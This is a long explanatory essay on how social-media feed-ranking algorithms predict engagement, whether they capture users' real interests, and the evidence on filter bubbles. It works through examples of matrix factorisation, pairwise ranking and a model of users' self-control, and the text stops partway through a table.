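# Can a feed-ranking algorithm model what a user is really interested in? Interest modelling and the filter bubble

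## How a feed chooses posts, and what is in dispute

A feed-ranking algorithm is software that chooses and orders the posts a person sees on a social media service. X's "For You" page, Facebook Reels and Instagram Reels each use one. Early social media feeds mostly showed the newest posts from accounts a person followed. A ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the person does not follow, and it orders all of them by a prediction about that person. The prediction is based mainly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards posts, such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing and skipping.

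There are two disputes about these systems. The first is whether a feed that reliably predicts which videos someone will watch has learned what draws that person to them, or only which subjects the person has lingered on before. The second is whether personalised feeds narrow the range of what people see, and whether that changes what they believe. People usually call this the filter-bubble question, and it is older than most of today's feeds.

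### From millions of posts to one screen

Outsiders know how feeds work mostly from what the companies publish. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes "system cards", short plain-language descriptions of each ranking system. X, then called Twitter, published code in 2023. This was the first time a major platform had made its engagement formula public, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X released a much larger codebase in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting the news site TechCrunch, puts it at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one and says it includes the weights on different signals. As Slashdot's readers pointed out, nobody outside X can check that the published code is the code X runs.

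Suppose a viewer spends an evening watching one person restore an old mechanical watch and another strip and re-season a rusted cast-iron pan. Subject labels would put the videos under "watches" and "cookware", which are their topics. In both, the viewer enjoyed seeing someone work slowly and patiently by hand to make a ruined object usable again. That is the underlying interest, the thing that draws a person to a post, and it can be a style, a mood, a purpose or a maker as easily as a subject.

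When the app requests posts, the system selects them in two stages. Retrieval narrows millions of posts to hundreds or thousands of candidates, using methods fast enough to run over all of them. Ranking then scores the candidates with a slower, more accurate model and sorts them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes this process in X's August code. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Another, called Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar viewers and posts close together. Together the sources supply a few thousand candidates. Ranking keeps 50 of them, 15 more than the 35 the viewer gets, because a later visibility check removes some. The ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, and X adapted it from the Grok language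 model.

Meta's feeds follow the same plan with different numbers. According to the *Facebook Reels AI system* card, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model leaves roughly 10 to 100 reels for the final scoring. The figure is about 100 in *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* and about 1,000 in *Facebook Video AI system*.

Ranking can only order the posts that retrieval returns. If retrieval returns only videos of watches and pans, ranking cannot show the viewer a video of a joiner fitting a new handle to a chisel. Whether a feed can find "patient repair" therefore depends on both stages, although most of the attention has gone to the published weights, which apply only to ranking.

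### One score from many predictions

X's ranking model does not produce a figure for "interest". For each candidate it estimates about sixty separate quantities, most of them probabilities: that this viewer will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author, report it. A formula then combines them:

score(viewer, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | viewer, post)

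P is the estimated chance that this viewer takes the action on seeing this post, and the sum runs over all the actions. If each action earned its weight in points, the score would be the number of points to expect from showing the post to this viewer once. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The weights are constants in a configuration file, and X's engineers can change them whenever they like. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, gives these values for mid-August 2026, among others:

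| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight in the table multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Antipov recounts that X's developers added this correction to the code the day after the release. Some users had divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they would barely affect a score without a very large weight. Similarly, a weight of 20 on a rare action can add less to a score than a weight of 0.5 on a common one, so *X algorithm insights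 highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) is too quick to conclude that the system is mainly designed to drive shares.

Suppose two candidates reach the ranking stage for the restoration viewer. One is the chisel video, and the other is a post accusing a famous watch brand of overcharging for repairs, with a heated argument in the replies. The example below uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August, and its sum leaves out the other roughly fifty terms.

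| Action | Weight | Chisel: chance | Chisel: points | Watch quarrel: chance | Watch quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.004 | −0.173 |
| **Score** | | | **0.164** | | **0.237** |

The quarrel ranks first because of the weight on replies, even though the viewer is more than three times as likely to like the chisel video and half as likely to reject it. If the reply weight were below about 3.5, the chisel video would rank first, even with the same predictions about the viewer. So a feed that keeps showing the wrong posts may have a poor model of the person, or a good model and a formula that counts the wrong actions.

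The formula also changes often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from December 2026 by a user named Mick, gives the like weight as 0.708 and the "Not interested" weight as −55.72. If those two weights are used in the example and the others stay the same, the quarrel's lead shrinks, with a score of 0.200 against 0.180.

X adjusts the scores before showing the posts. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. A further step selects from the top posts to reduce near-duplicates, even if that means choosing some with lower scores. The engineers evidently expected that ranking by raw scores alone would make the feed repetitive.

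Meta's cards list predictions without their weights. For Facebook Reels, the predictions include how long a person will watch and whether they will finish the reel, like it, hide it or ask for less of the same. To predict whether someone will hide a reel, Meta uses, among other signals, "how much the reel's topic matches topics you tend to watch". For predicting a like, it lists no topic signal, only the viewer's recent activity, the author, and how often other people have watched the reel to the end. This kind of feed therefore does more than match topics, but that alone doesn't show whether it can model an interest in patient repair. Some of Meta's predictions also draw on users' answers to surveys, as the company explained in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023).

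### What "modelling an interest" can mean

People who disagree about whether feeds model interests are often talking about different achievements.

The least demanding form of interest modelling is predicting the viewer's next action. For example, the model gives the chisel video a 20% chance of a like, and across many similar showings the viewer likes about one in five. The scoring formula requires these predictions, and platforms can continuously check them against their own logs.

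Capturing why a post appeals is harder. A system that had done this for the restoration viewer would treat the watch and the pan as two examples of patient repair. It would give a high rating to the chisel, or to a bookbinder mending a torn atlas, before the viewer had opened a video about tools or books. It would also predict little interest in a showroom tour of new luxury watches. A feed can predict well without doing any of this. If it classifies the viewer as interested in watches and happens to keep offering watch restorations, the viewer will keep watching and the predictions will look excellent. The mistake will show only when the feed tries a watch video that involves no repair, or a repair video about something else. A system might also correctly identify the appeal of patient repair and still mispredict the next tap, because the viewer is late for work and wants the weather.

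A feed can also match what a person endorses, meaning the interests they claim when asked and want the feed to serve. Our viewer may reply to every argument about watch prices and yet, if asked, say they want none of them. A system could correctly infer why the viewer replies (they cannot let a false claim about watches stand) and still show them posts they would rather not see. A system can also serve an endorsed interest without modelling why it appeals, as when someone types "restoration videos" into a settings box and receives them.

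There is some evidence that what people engage with on real feeds differs from what they endorse. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds on the same values. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that fitted them. The researchers explain this by saying that people respond to what provokes them. But values differ from interests, so someone who prizes humility can enjoy videos of very expensive watches, and a person may still want to know about a post that offends their values. The study gives good reason to doubt that engagement indicates endorsement, but only a rough idea of how far feeds miss the interests people would endorse.

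### Where the filter bubble came from

Worry about personalised media is older than social media. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" for a virtual newspaper made to one reader's taste. Students at the lab built an early version called Fishwrap. The law professor Cass Sunstein later described the Daily Me as a danger to democratic debate in his book *Republic.com*.

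The reader of a Daily Me chooses what goes in it. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that companies had begun to make that choice for people, based on their clicks and searches, and that most people didn't know. In his best-known example, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results featured the revolution prominently, while another's left it out. The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five people of differing politics and got nearly identical pages. Both tests were too small to be conclusive.

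A filter bubble, as the term is now usually used, is a narrowed range of information that personalisation produces around a user, often without the user knowing. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. A village pub can be an echo chamber, and so can a strictly chronological feed if the user follows only politicians from one party. A filter bubble can also form without an echo chamber. If the restoration viewer's feed shrinks to watches and pans, the viewer misses a great deal of other information but sees no political opinions.

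Pariser's thesis runs together three claims that researchers can test separately.

1. *Feeds narrow exposure.* People with personalised feeds see a smaller range of topics, sources or viewpoints than they otherwise would. A lot hangs on "otherwise". A feed might be narrower than a national newspaper and still wider than the list of accounts the same person follows.
2. *The algorithm causes the narrowing, rather than the user.* A clean test changes the ranking and leaves the person, and the accounts the person follows, as they were. Over longer periods the two causes tangle, because of a feedback loop in which the feed learns from responses to posts that it chose itself.
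3. *The narrowing changes beliefs.* Here researchers have to measure what people think as well as what they see. Somebody can scroll past one-sided posts for months and come out with the same opinions.

The Egypt searches bear only on the first claim, and they are weak evidence for it because two people can get different results without either set being narrow. The Stanford study does not fit the thesis well. If people reply to posts that anger them, and the ranking responds to those replies, a personalised feed could show them more disagreement than they would have sought out.

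### The competing views

Some people argue that behaviour is enough to model interests. They hold that what millions of people do reveals their preferences better than what they report, and that the reasons behind a taste show up in the patterns whether or not anyone names them. Critics, including some in the industry, respond that engagement misstates what people want. *Retentive Relevance* (2025), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, calls clicks and likes noisy, sparse and insufficient for capturing long-term satisfaction. Some engineers expect language models to fill the gap by reading posts and describing in ordinary words what, for example, a watch and a pan that appeal to the same user have in common. Others would ask users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports on a ranking model built around a survey with a single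 question, which PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) gives as "How well does this video match your interests?" A more radical approach is to give users the controls, as in AT Protocol's *MySky*, a feed on the social network Bluesky with a settings panel that displays its whole ranking pipeline.

Those who side with Pariser on the filter bubble accept all three claims and regard the result as a threat to public life. Sceptics reply that people do most of the narrowing themselves, through the accounts they follow and the sites they visit. Others with a view between these two accept that ranking changes what people see but doubt that it does much to change what they believe. Other critics think the bubble is the wrong description, and that the problem with engagement ranking is how often it exposes people to strangers they can't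 stand.

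## The case that behaviour alone reveals interests

Defenders of behaviour-based feeds can argue that a feed needs no description of what the restoration viewer enjoys, so it doesn't matter that "watches" is a poor one. Someone with a taste for patient repair will keep choosing repair videos, whatever their topic, and skipping unboxings and price reviews on the same topics. One person's choices are noisy and show this pattern only faintly, but a large platform records the choices of hundreds of millions of people, many of whom share the taste. A model trained on all those choices can learn the pattern without topic labels, even when nobody has a name for the taste.

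Early evidence that behaviour alone can reveal interests came from film ratings. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) described the method behind their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. They applied it to a table of ratings, with no information about genre or plot, and plotted the films along the two strongest patterns it found. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious stories with strong female leads. The other ran from quirky independent films such as *Punch-Drunk Love* to formulaic ones such as *Armageddon*. This second pattern doesn't correspond to a genre, and the model wasn't programmed to find it.

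Collaborative filtering predicts one person's response to an item from other people's responses. Content filtering instead uses descriptions of the items, such as the scores that trained analysts at the radio service Pandora gave each song on hundreds of musical traits. Koren and colleagues judged collaborative filtering to be generally more accurate, and better at capturing qualities that are hard to describe, but it can't assess a new item that nobody has responded to yet. It may soon have enough responses, however. Pilászy and Tikk (2009), in *Recommending new movies*, found that only ten ratings of a new film predicted other people's opinions of it better than its metadata did. Their comparison predates language models, which can describe a film far more fully than a catalogue entry does.

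### A score from two vectors

Matrix factorisation is the form of collaborative filtering that Koren and colleagues used. Imagine a table with a row for every person, a column for every post, and a response in the few cells where a person has come across a post. The method gives each person and each post a vector, which is a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results:

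score(viewer, post) = viewer vector · post vector = Σ (viewer's number on an axis × post's number on that axis)

Each position in the list is an axis that represents some quality. A high number there in a post's vector means the post has a lot of that quality, and a high number in a viewer's vector means the viewer responds to it. Unlike the weighted score in X's ranking formula, this score measures only how well the post matches the viewer.

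Suppose there are three axes, for watches, cookware and restoration. The watch restoration video is (1, 0, 1) and the pan restoration video is (0, 1, 1). The simplest way to get a vector for the viewer is to average the two, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). Restoration scores highest because it appears in both videos, while watches and cookware appear in one each. The feed then has to choose between two new videos, one of somebody restoring a pocket knife and one of somebody unboxing a watch.

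| Post | Watches | Cookware | Restoration | Score with three axes | Score without the restoration axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch restoration (already seen) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pan restoration (already seen) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Knife restoration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Watch unboxing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With three axes, the knife video scores twice as high as the watch unboxing, although the viewer has never opened a video about knives. Without the restoration axis, the knife video scores 0 and the feed recommends the unboxing. So the criticism that feeds model only topics applies to the two-axis model but not to the three-axis one.

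### Where the axes come from

Nobody sets these numbers by hand, and in a real model the axes have no labels. Training starts from arbitrary numbers. The system predicts a response that it already has on record, measures the error and adjusts both vectors. For star ratings, Koren and colleagues give these adjustments, where e is the actual rating minus the predicted one:

post vector ← post vector + γ (e × viewer vector − λ × post vector)

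viewer vector ← viewer vector + γ (e × post vector − λ × viewer vector)

The constant γ sets the size of each step, and λ sets the strength of a pull towards zero, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the data. When someone likes a post more than the model predicted, the two vectors move towards each other. After millions of adjustments, posts that the same people like have similar vectors. Co-engagement, meaning the same people engaging with the same posts, is the only information plain matrix factorisation has about what two posts have in common.

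Feeds rarely get star ratings. They get clicks and viewing times, and as Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, pointed out, such records contain little evidence of what people dislike. Someone who never watched a video may have no interest in it or may never have come across it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, proposed a way round this called Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which learns from pairs. It takes a post i that the viewer engaged with and a post j that they did not, and assumes that the viewer prefers i. The model turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

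P(viewer prefers i to j) = σ(score of i − score of j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large lead for i gives a probability close to 1. Training then looks for the vectors that maximise

Σ ln σ(score of i − score of j) − λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in the vectors)

with the first sum running over all the recorded pairs. Only the order of the posts matters, which suits a feed, because a feed has to decide what goes above what.

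For the restoration viewer, the knife video scores 0.5 higher than the unboxing, so the model gives a 62% chance that the viewer prefers the knife video. Without the restoration axis, the difference is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. If the viewer then watches the knife video and not the unboxing, the remaining error is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The training step moves the viewer's vector by that error times the step size, in the direction of the knife video's vector minus the unboxing's. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the pull towards zero, the viewer's vector goes from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to about (0.46, 0.5, 1.04). That change alone raises the probability to 64%. The same step moves the knife video's vector slightly towards the viewer's.

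Training can produce a restoration axis even if nobody has thought of restoration as a category. Suppose that so far the model has used its numbers only to separate watches from cookware. A watch restoration and a watch unboxing then have the same vector, so the model predicts the same audience for both. But some people watch the restorations and skip the unboxings, and many of them also watch pan restorations. The model's predictions for these people are repeatedly wrong in the same way. Giving both restorations and these people a high number at the same unused position reduces all of those errors together, and training gradually finds this solution.

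Behaviour reveals a taste to the model only if enough people share it. An axis that improves predictions for a few dozen people barely reduces the total error, and the model has a limited number of axes to cover all tastes. In *Retrieval Augmentation via User Interest Clustering*, Lyu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), researchers at Meta and the University of Rochester, note that niche interests are scarce in training data. When they tested a basic engagement model on a public set of film ratings, it favoured popular films even though people often chose less popular ones, and it served the most active users best.

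The feed must also have shown people posts from different topics. If it showed watch restorations only to people who like watches and pan restorations only to cooks, the logs contain nobody who engaged with both, and the model can't learn the axis from them. Bayesian Personalized Ranking can make this worse by adding false evidence. Training may treat a pan restoration that the viewer has never seen as post j, the one the viewer supposedly likes less, and push it away from the viewer. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged that the posts a person hasn't engaged with include some they would want. A system can avoid this false evidence by training only on posts it has shown the viewer, but it would still have no record of people engaging with both kinds of restoration.

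### From stored vectors to whole histories

Plain matrix factorisation stores one vector for each person and each post, so a post from a minute ago has no vector. Two-tower retrieval computes the vectors with two neural networks. The user tower turns a person's details and history into a vector, called an embedding, and the post tower turns each post into another. The system then searches for the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the person's, the same multiply-and-add score as before. Because a post's embedding doesn't depend on who is looking, the system can compute millions of them in advance and use a fast approximate search to find the highest-scoring posts. X described this design in the code it released in January 2026, and *CS3* (2026) describes a two-tower system in an advertising service with over 400 million daily users.

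X's user tower, like its ranking model, is a transformer. Its input includes a list of past events, each made up of a post, its author, what the viewer did and where in the app they did it. A transformer uses attention, which gives each past event its own weight for each prediction. For the chisel video, the two restorations could get heavy weights and last night's weather posts almost none. The model can therefore use the whole history without first averaging it.

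X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and relies on the transformer to learn relevance from engagement. This is about as plain a statement of the behavioural view as any large platform has published. But X still uses some labels. In May 2026 it added a retrieval source based on topics and a service that sorts posts into categories, among other jobs.

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer that now ranks most of the traffic on LinkedIn's feed, which has 1.2 billion members. For each member, the model takes up to 1,000 recent posts from the past year, each followed by the member's response, and learns by predicting each response. LinkedIn's engineers dropped about 80% of the previous model's features because those features no longer improved accuracy. In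 live tests, members spent 2.10% more time on the feed, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%.

Hertel and colleagues had earlier tried a language model. They wrote out each candidate post's features as text, asked whether the member would click, and used the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the prediction. The model never beat the existing system in live use. It did well on posts from strangers but badly on posts from a member's own network, because text conveyed the strength of a relationship poorly. A defender of behaviour could cite this result, since LinkedIn's members had shown by their actions whose posts they cared about, and the text description lost that information.

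The order and timing of actions can even hint at why someone took them. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to a like late in a video than to an early one, because the person still approves after watching most of it. A follow and then a like suggests a strong interest in the video's creator. Boosting posts based on such predictions, along with a few related changes, raised the platform's measure of user retention by about 0.16%.

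Other large services have moved in the same direction. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a 0.73% rise in watch time in a one-week test on the short-video app Kuaishou. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) describes the transformer over behaviour sequences that TikTok now uses for its shopping ads. The model processes a person's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) uses one transformer for retrieval, preliminary ranking and final ranking. In a test on half of a platform's traffic, it raised sales per user by 9.74% compared with using three separate models. If such designs spread, the split between a crude retrieval model and a more precise ranking model will matter less.

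### Does behaviour need help from content?

The strongest evidence against behaviour alone comes from *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an industry study of models that Meta uses for ads on Facebook Feed and Reels. The study compared a model that identified items only by number with one that also received embeddings computed from text and images. It then increased each model from one layer to four, which can help a model find more complex patterns. The numbers below show the change in prediction error against a common reference, and lower is better.

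| Input | One layer | Four layers | Gain from added depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification numbers only | +0.06% | −0.01% | 0.07 |
| Identification numbers and content embeddings | 0.00% | −0.118% | 0.118 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model without content used most of its extra capacity to memorise patterns of identification numbers. They call content features a "prerequisite" for effective scaling. That is too strong for these figures, since Meta treats an improvement of 0.02% as meaningful and the model without content gained more than three times that. Longer histories also brought the largest improvement per unit of added computing. But the content embeddings clearly helped, and they helped the deeper model more.

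Content matters most when behaviour hasn't had time to accumulate. *FLUID* (2026) notes that models based on ID numbers get much worse when items are short-lived, such as livestreams. At LinkedIn, the new model brought no significant gain for new members. For members with fewer than ten recorded actions, the engineers improved predictions by adding a language model's embedding of the member's profile. They also had to add a candidate post's popularity separately, because a member's history doesn't show how popular the post is with everyone else.

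For most of the past two decades, industrial systems identified items by meaningless numbers, according to Niu's *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026). Many engineers are now replacing these with "semantic IDs", codes computed mainly from an item's text, images or sound, so that similar items get similar codes. Behaviour still matters for accuracy, according to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, and engineers have several ways to build co-engagement into the codes. But the claim that behaviour alone is enough looks weaker than it did ten years ago. The claim that a system can do without topic labels has held up better, because an embedding of a video's images and sound isn't a topic label either. It may place two restoration videos close together because both show hands, tools and rust.

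### One person, several interests

Averaging worked for the restoration viewer because the two videos had something in common. But a viewer might like watch reviews, at (1, 0) on the watch and cookware axes, and cookware reviews, at (0, 1), for unrelated reasons. The average of the two is (0.5, 0.5). A novelty kitchen timer in the shape of a watch, at (0.7, 0.7), then scores 0.7, while the reviews the viewer actually enjoys score 0.5 each. Changing the balance between the two interests doesn't help, because no vector with two positive numbers can score both kinds of review above the timer.

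In *PinnerSage*, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) merged the embeddings of three images from Pinterest, a service for saving images. The images were about painting, shoes and science fiction, but the merged embedding was nearest to the concept "energy boosting breakfast".

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) proves that when a system represents each person with a single vector, it may be unable to recommend certain posts together to anyone, even if it can recommend every post to somebody. This limit is mathematical, so more data won't remove it. Suppose the system recommends two posts at a time and all post vectors have the same length, so that they lie on the surface of a sphere. Each post has a region of the sphere containing the points nearer to it than to any other post. The system can recommend two posts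 together only if their regions touch.

The algorithm serves people with unusual combinations of tastes less well. If most people who like opera dislike wrestling, training moves the two apart, and someone who loves both may be shown only one, even if their own history includes both. Guo and colleagues warn that members of cultural minorities may be especially affected, because the majority's indifference to posts from a minority culture can push those posts far from everything else its members like.

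Their remedy is to give each person several vectors and score a post by whichever one fits it best. With separate vectors for watch reviews and cookware reviews, both kinds of review score 1 and the kitchen timer stays at 0.7. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of modelling several interests back to at least 2005. It became popular after 2019, when a system called MIND used several vectors per shopper on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Tmall. Pinterest's system grouped the images each person had saved or clicked in the past 90 days. A light user might have three to five groups and a heavy user 75 to 100. For each group, the system stored the most central image rather than an average, which could have represented an unrelated subject such as breakfast.

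Several vectors can still end up representing one interest, a problem engineers call interest collapse. In *SetMIR*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trace it to the usual training method, which assigns each item a person engaged with to the nearest vector and updates only that vector. A vector with an early advantage can end up with nearly all the items, leaving the others untrained. At Snap, the company behind Snapchat, Liu and colleagues instead matched items to vectors one to one, and trained the model to recognise which vectors a person needed at the moment. The system used an average of 6.7 of its ten available vectors, compared with about two when they restored the old matching rule. In a live test on product ads, the new retrieval source raised the overall rate at which ads led to purchases or similar actions by 3.1%.

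Suppose the system stores the restoration viewer's watch restoration and pan restoration as two separate vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and takes the higher score for each candidate. The knife restoration and the watch unboxing then both score 1. Averaging favoured the knife restoration because it weakened the two topics but kept the interest in restoration that they shared. Storing the vectors separately loses that advantage. A system that grouped the two restorations together would keep it, but grouping by distance tends to follow topics, because with these vectors a watch restoration is closer to a watch unboxing than to a pan restoration. Multi-interest models can therefore serve someone's separate topics well while missing the taste that connects them. A ranking transformer has a better chance of capturing that taste because it compares each candidate with the whole history, but it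 only receives the candidates that retrieval has passed on.

### What good predictions leave open

Meta's interest clusters are based on behaviour alone. Lyu and colleagues link two posts whenever at least one person has engaged with both, then use an algorithm to find groups of posts with many links among them. They call each group an interest. Meta has used the method for short-video recommendation in several products. One group might contain watch videos, another might contain videos of patient repair work across many topics, and a third might contain whatever fans of one famous creator watch. The method doesn't distinguish between these three kinds of group.

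Engineers can inspect the posts in a cluster and guess what they share, but the numbers in a vector are harder to interpret. Koren and colleagues found clear meanings in their strongest patterns but warned that other axes can be "completely uninterpretable". One reason is that rotating every viewer's and every post's vector in the same way leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. A taste for restoration can then be spread over forty numbers, none of which means restoration by itself. The feed may serve that taste well, but nobody can look it up in the model, and the viewer can't check or correct it.

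An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the model has found what caused the behaviour. Hertel and colleagues at LinkedIn found that a member who spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session is more likely to spend that long on later ones, perhaps because the member has a free half-hour. The model learned to use this connection in training, where it had access to responses from earlier in the same session. Those responses weren't yet available in live use, so the engineers shuffled the posts within each session to stop the model relying on them. This fixed the overfitting they had observed, in which a model fits its training data in ways that don't carry over to new data. Engineers could easily miss a connection that has nothing to do with interest but still holds in live use, because it would cause no such mismatch.

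Koren and colleagues suggested giving more weight to repeated actions, since a single one may have causes unrelated to preference. This helps with accidents, but not when the misleading cause also repeats. The axis called "restoration" in the example could stand for videos without talking, close-ups of hands, or videos of about nine minutes. As long as these features occur together in the posts people see, they all predict the same clicks. Their predictions differ only for an unusual post, such as a loud, joke-filled restoration or a silent video of someone making pasta.

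A defender can reply that if a model predicts correctly even for the loud restoration post and the silent pasta post, it has captured everything that matters about the user's taste, and a stated reason would add only a verbal explanation. This reply has considerable force, because people are often wrong about why they like things. But it depends on results for posts like those. The live tests at LinkedIn, Kuaishou and Snap measured time, likes and purchases across ordinary traffic, and those figures could rise whether a model had learned that a user likes restoration or that they like silence.

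## The case that engagement misstates what people want

Suppose a feed correctly predicts how the restoration viewer will respond to the loud restoration and the silent pasta video. Critics of engagement ranking can accept that the feed has found a real pattern in what the viewer watches and still object that watching something is different from wanting it. They argue that the same action can have different causes, and that a longer record of actions won't show which one produced it.

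### One action, several motives

A feed can log the same entry for people who watch a video for different reasons. For example, three people might watch a video in which someone soaks a rusty watch in vinegar and says this is safe. One watches to the end because the cleaning is satisfying to see. Another soaked a grandfather's watch in vinegar last week and is afraid of having ruined it. The third doubts the claim and wants to see whether the dial survives.

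The log gives the feed only a total over motives:

P(finish) = Σ P(motive) × P(finish | motive)

Suppose 60% of viewers finish the video. Pleasure could account for 50 of those percentage points, fear for 5 and doubt for 5, or the split could be 10, 25 and 25. Another million showings would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't narrow down the split. Yet the best video to show next depends on why the viewer finished this one. A viewer who enjoyed it would like another restoration. A worried viewer needs a watchmaker's answer about vinegar and would then probably like to stop thinking about it. A doubtful viewer wants to see somebody test the claim.

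Accurate predictions about new posts don't show that a feed has modelled what someone wants, because fear can carry over to new posts just as pleasure does. If the worried viewer finishes every warning about damaged watches, a feed may correctly predict that they will also finish warnings about damaged clocks and cameras. These warnings reliably hold the viewer's attention, but the viewer might prefer never to see them again.

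Other kinds of behaviour can help. The doubter may open the comments, and the worried viewer may leave the app to look for a repairer. But the log doesn't record which of these patterns comes from people who were glad to have seen the video. Someone has to establish that by surveying a sample of viewers or making an assumption about psychology. So the argument holds for more data of the same kind, but is weaker for new kinds of data.

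*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI summarised. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the mismatch between people's values and the posts they responded to appeared in their replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein sees some evidence that the algorithm learns more from them than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

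X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the diagnosis. In a post on X reported by 404 Media, Bier said that the component predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that X had since multiplied its output by 15 when the post comes from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. People usually reply to friends to converse and more often quarrel with strangers, so X could use data it already had to separate the two motives. Its engineers still had to decide that an angry reply didn't mean the user wanted more posts like that.

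Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Lack of self-control gets most of the attention, but the options matter too, because even a disciplined viewer can only choose among the posts the feed has offered.

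### How a long session can be worth little

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that infers what its users want from their behaviour, when those users lack self-control. The model assumes that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the problems it describes don't come from advertising or greed. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing the guests empty it, although some of them were hoping the host would take it away.

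The model splits each person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and it alone decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- **p, the "moreishness" of the posts.** After each post, System 1 wants another with probability p. If it does, the person moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise System 2 decides.
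- **q, their "span".** After each post, System 2 is still interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, further posts are worth nothing to it.
- **v̄, their value.** This is what System 2 gets from an average post while it is still interested.
- **W, the value of the person's time elsewhere.** Every post costs this much, whether or not System 2 is enjoying it.

A session then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that the person would like to leave, but can't until a post fails to hook System 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

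posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, System 2 foresees this and doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero. The platform can count the posts but can't directly observe the net value.

Suppose the time the restoration viewer spends on each post would be worth 1 elsewhere. The posts in the feed are worth 2 each, have a span of 0.8, and aren't moreish at all. The viewer watches five posts on average and gains a net value of 5. The platform then tries three changes, each of which doubles the session length.

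| Feed | p | q | v̄ | Posts per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
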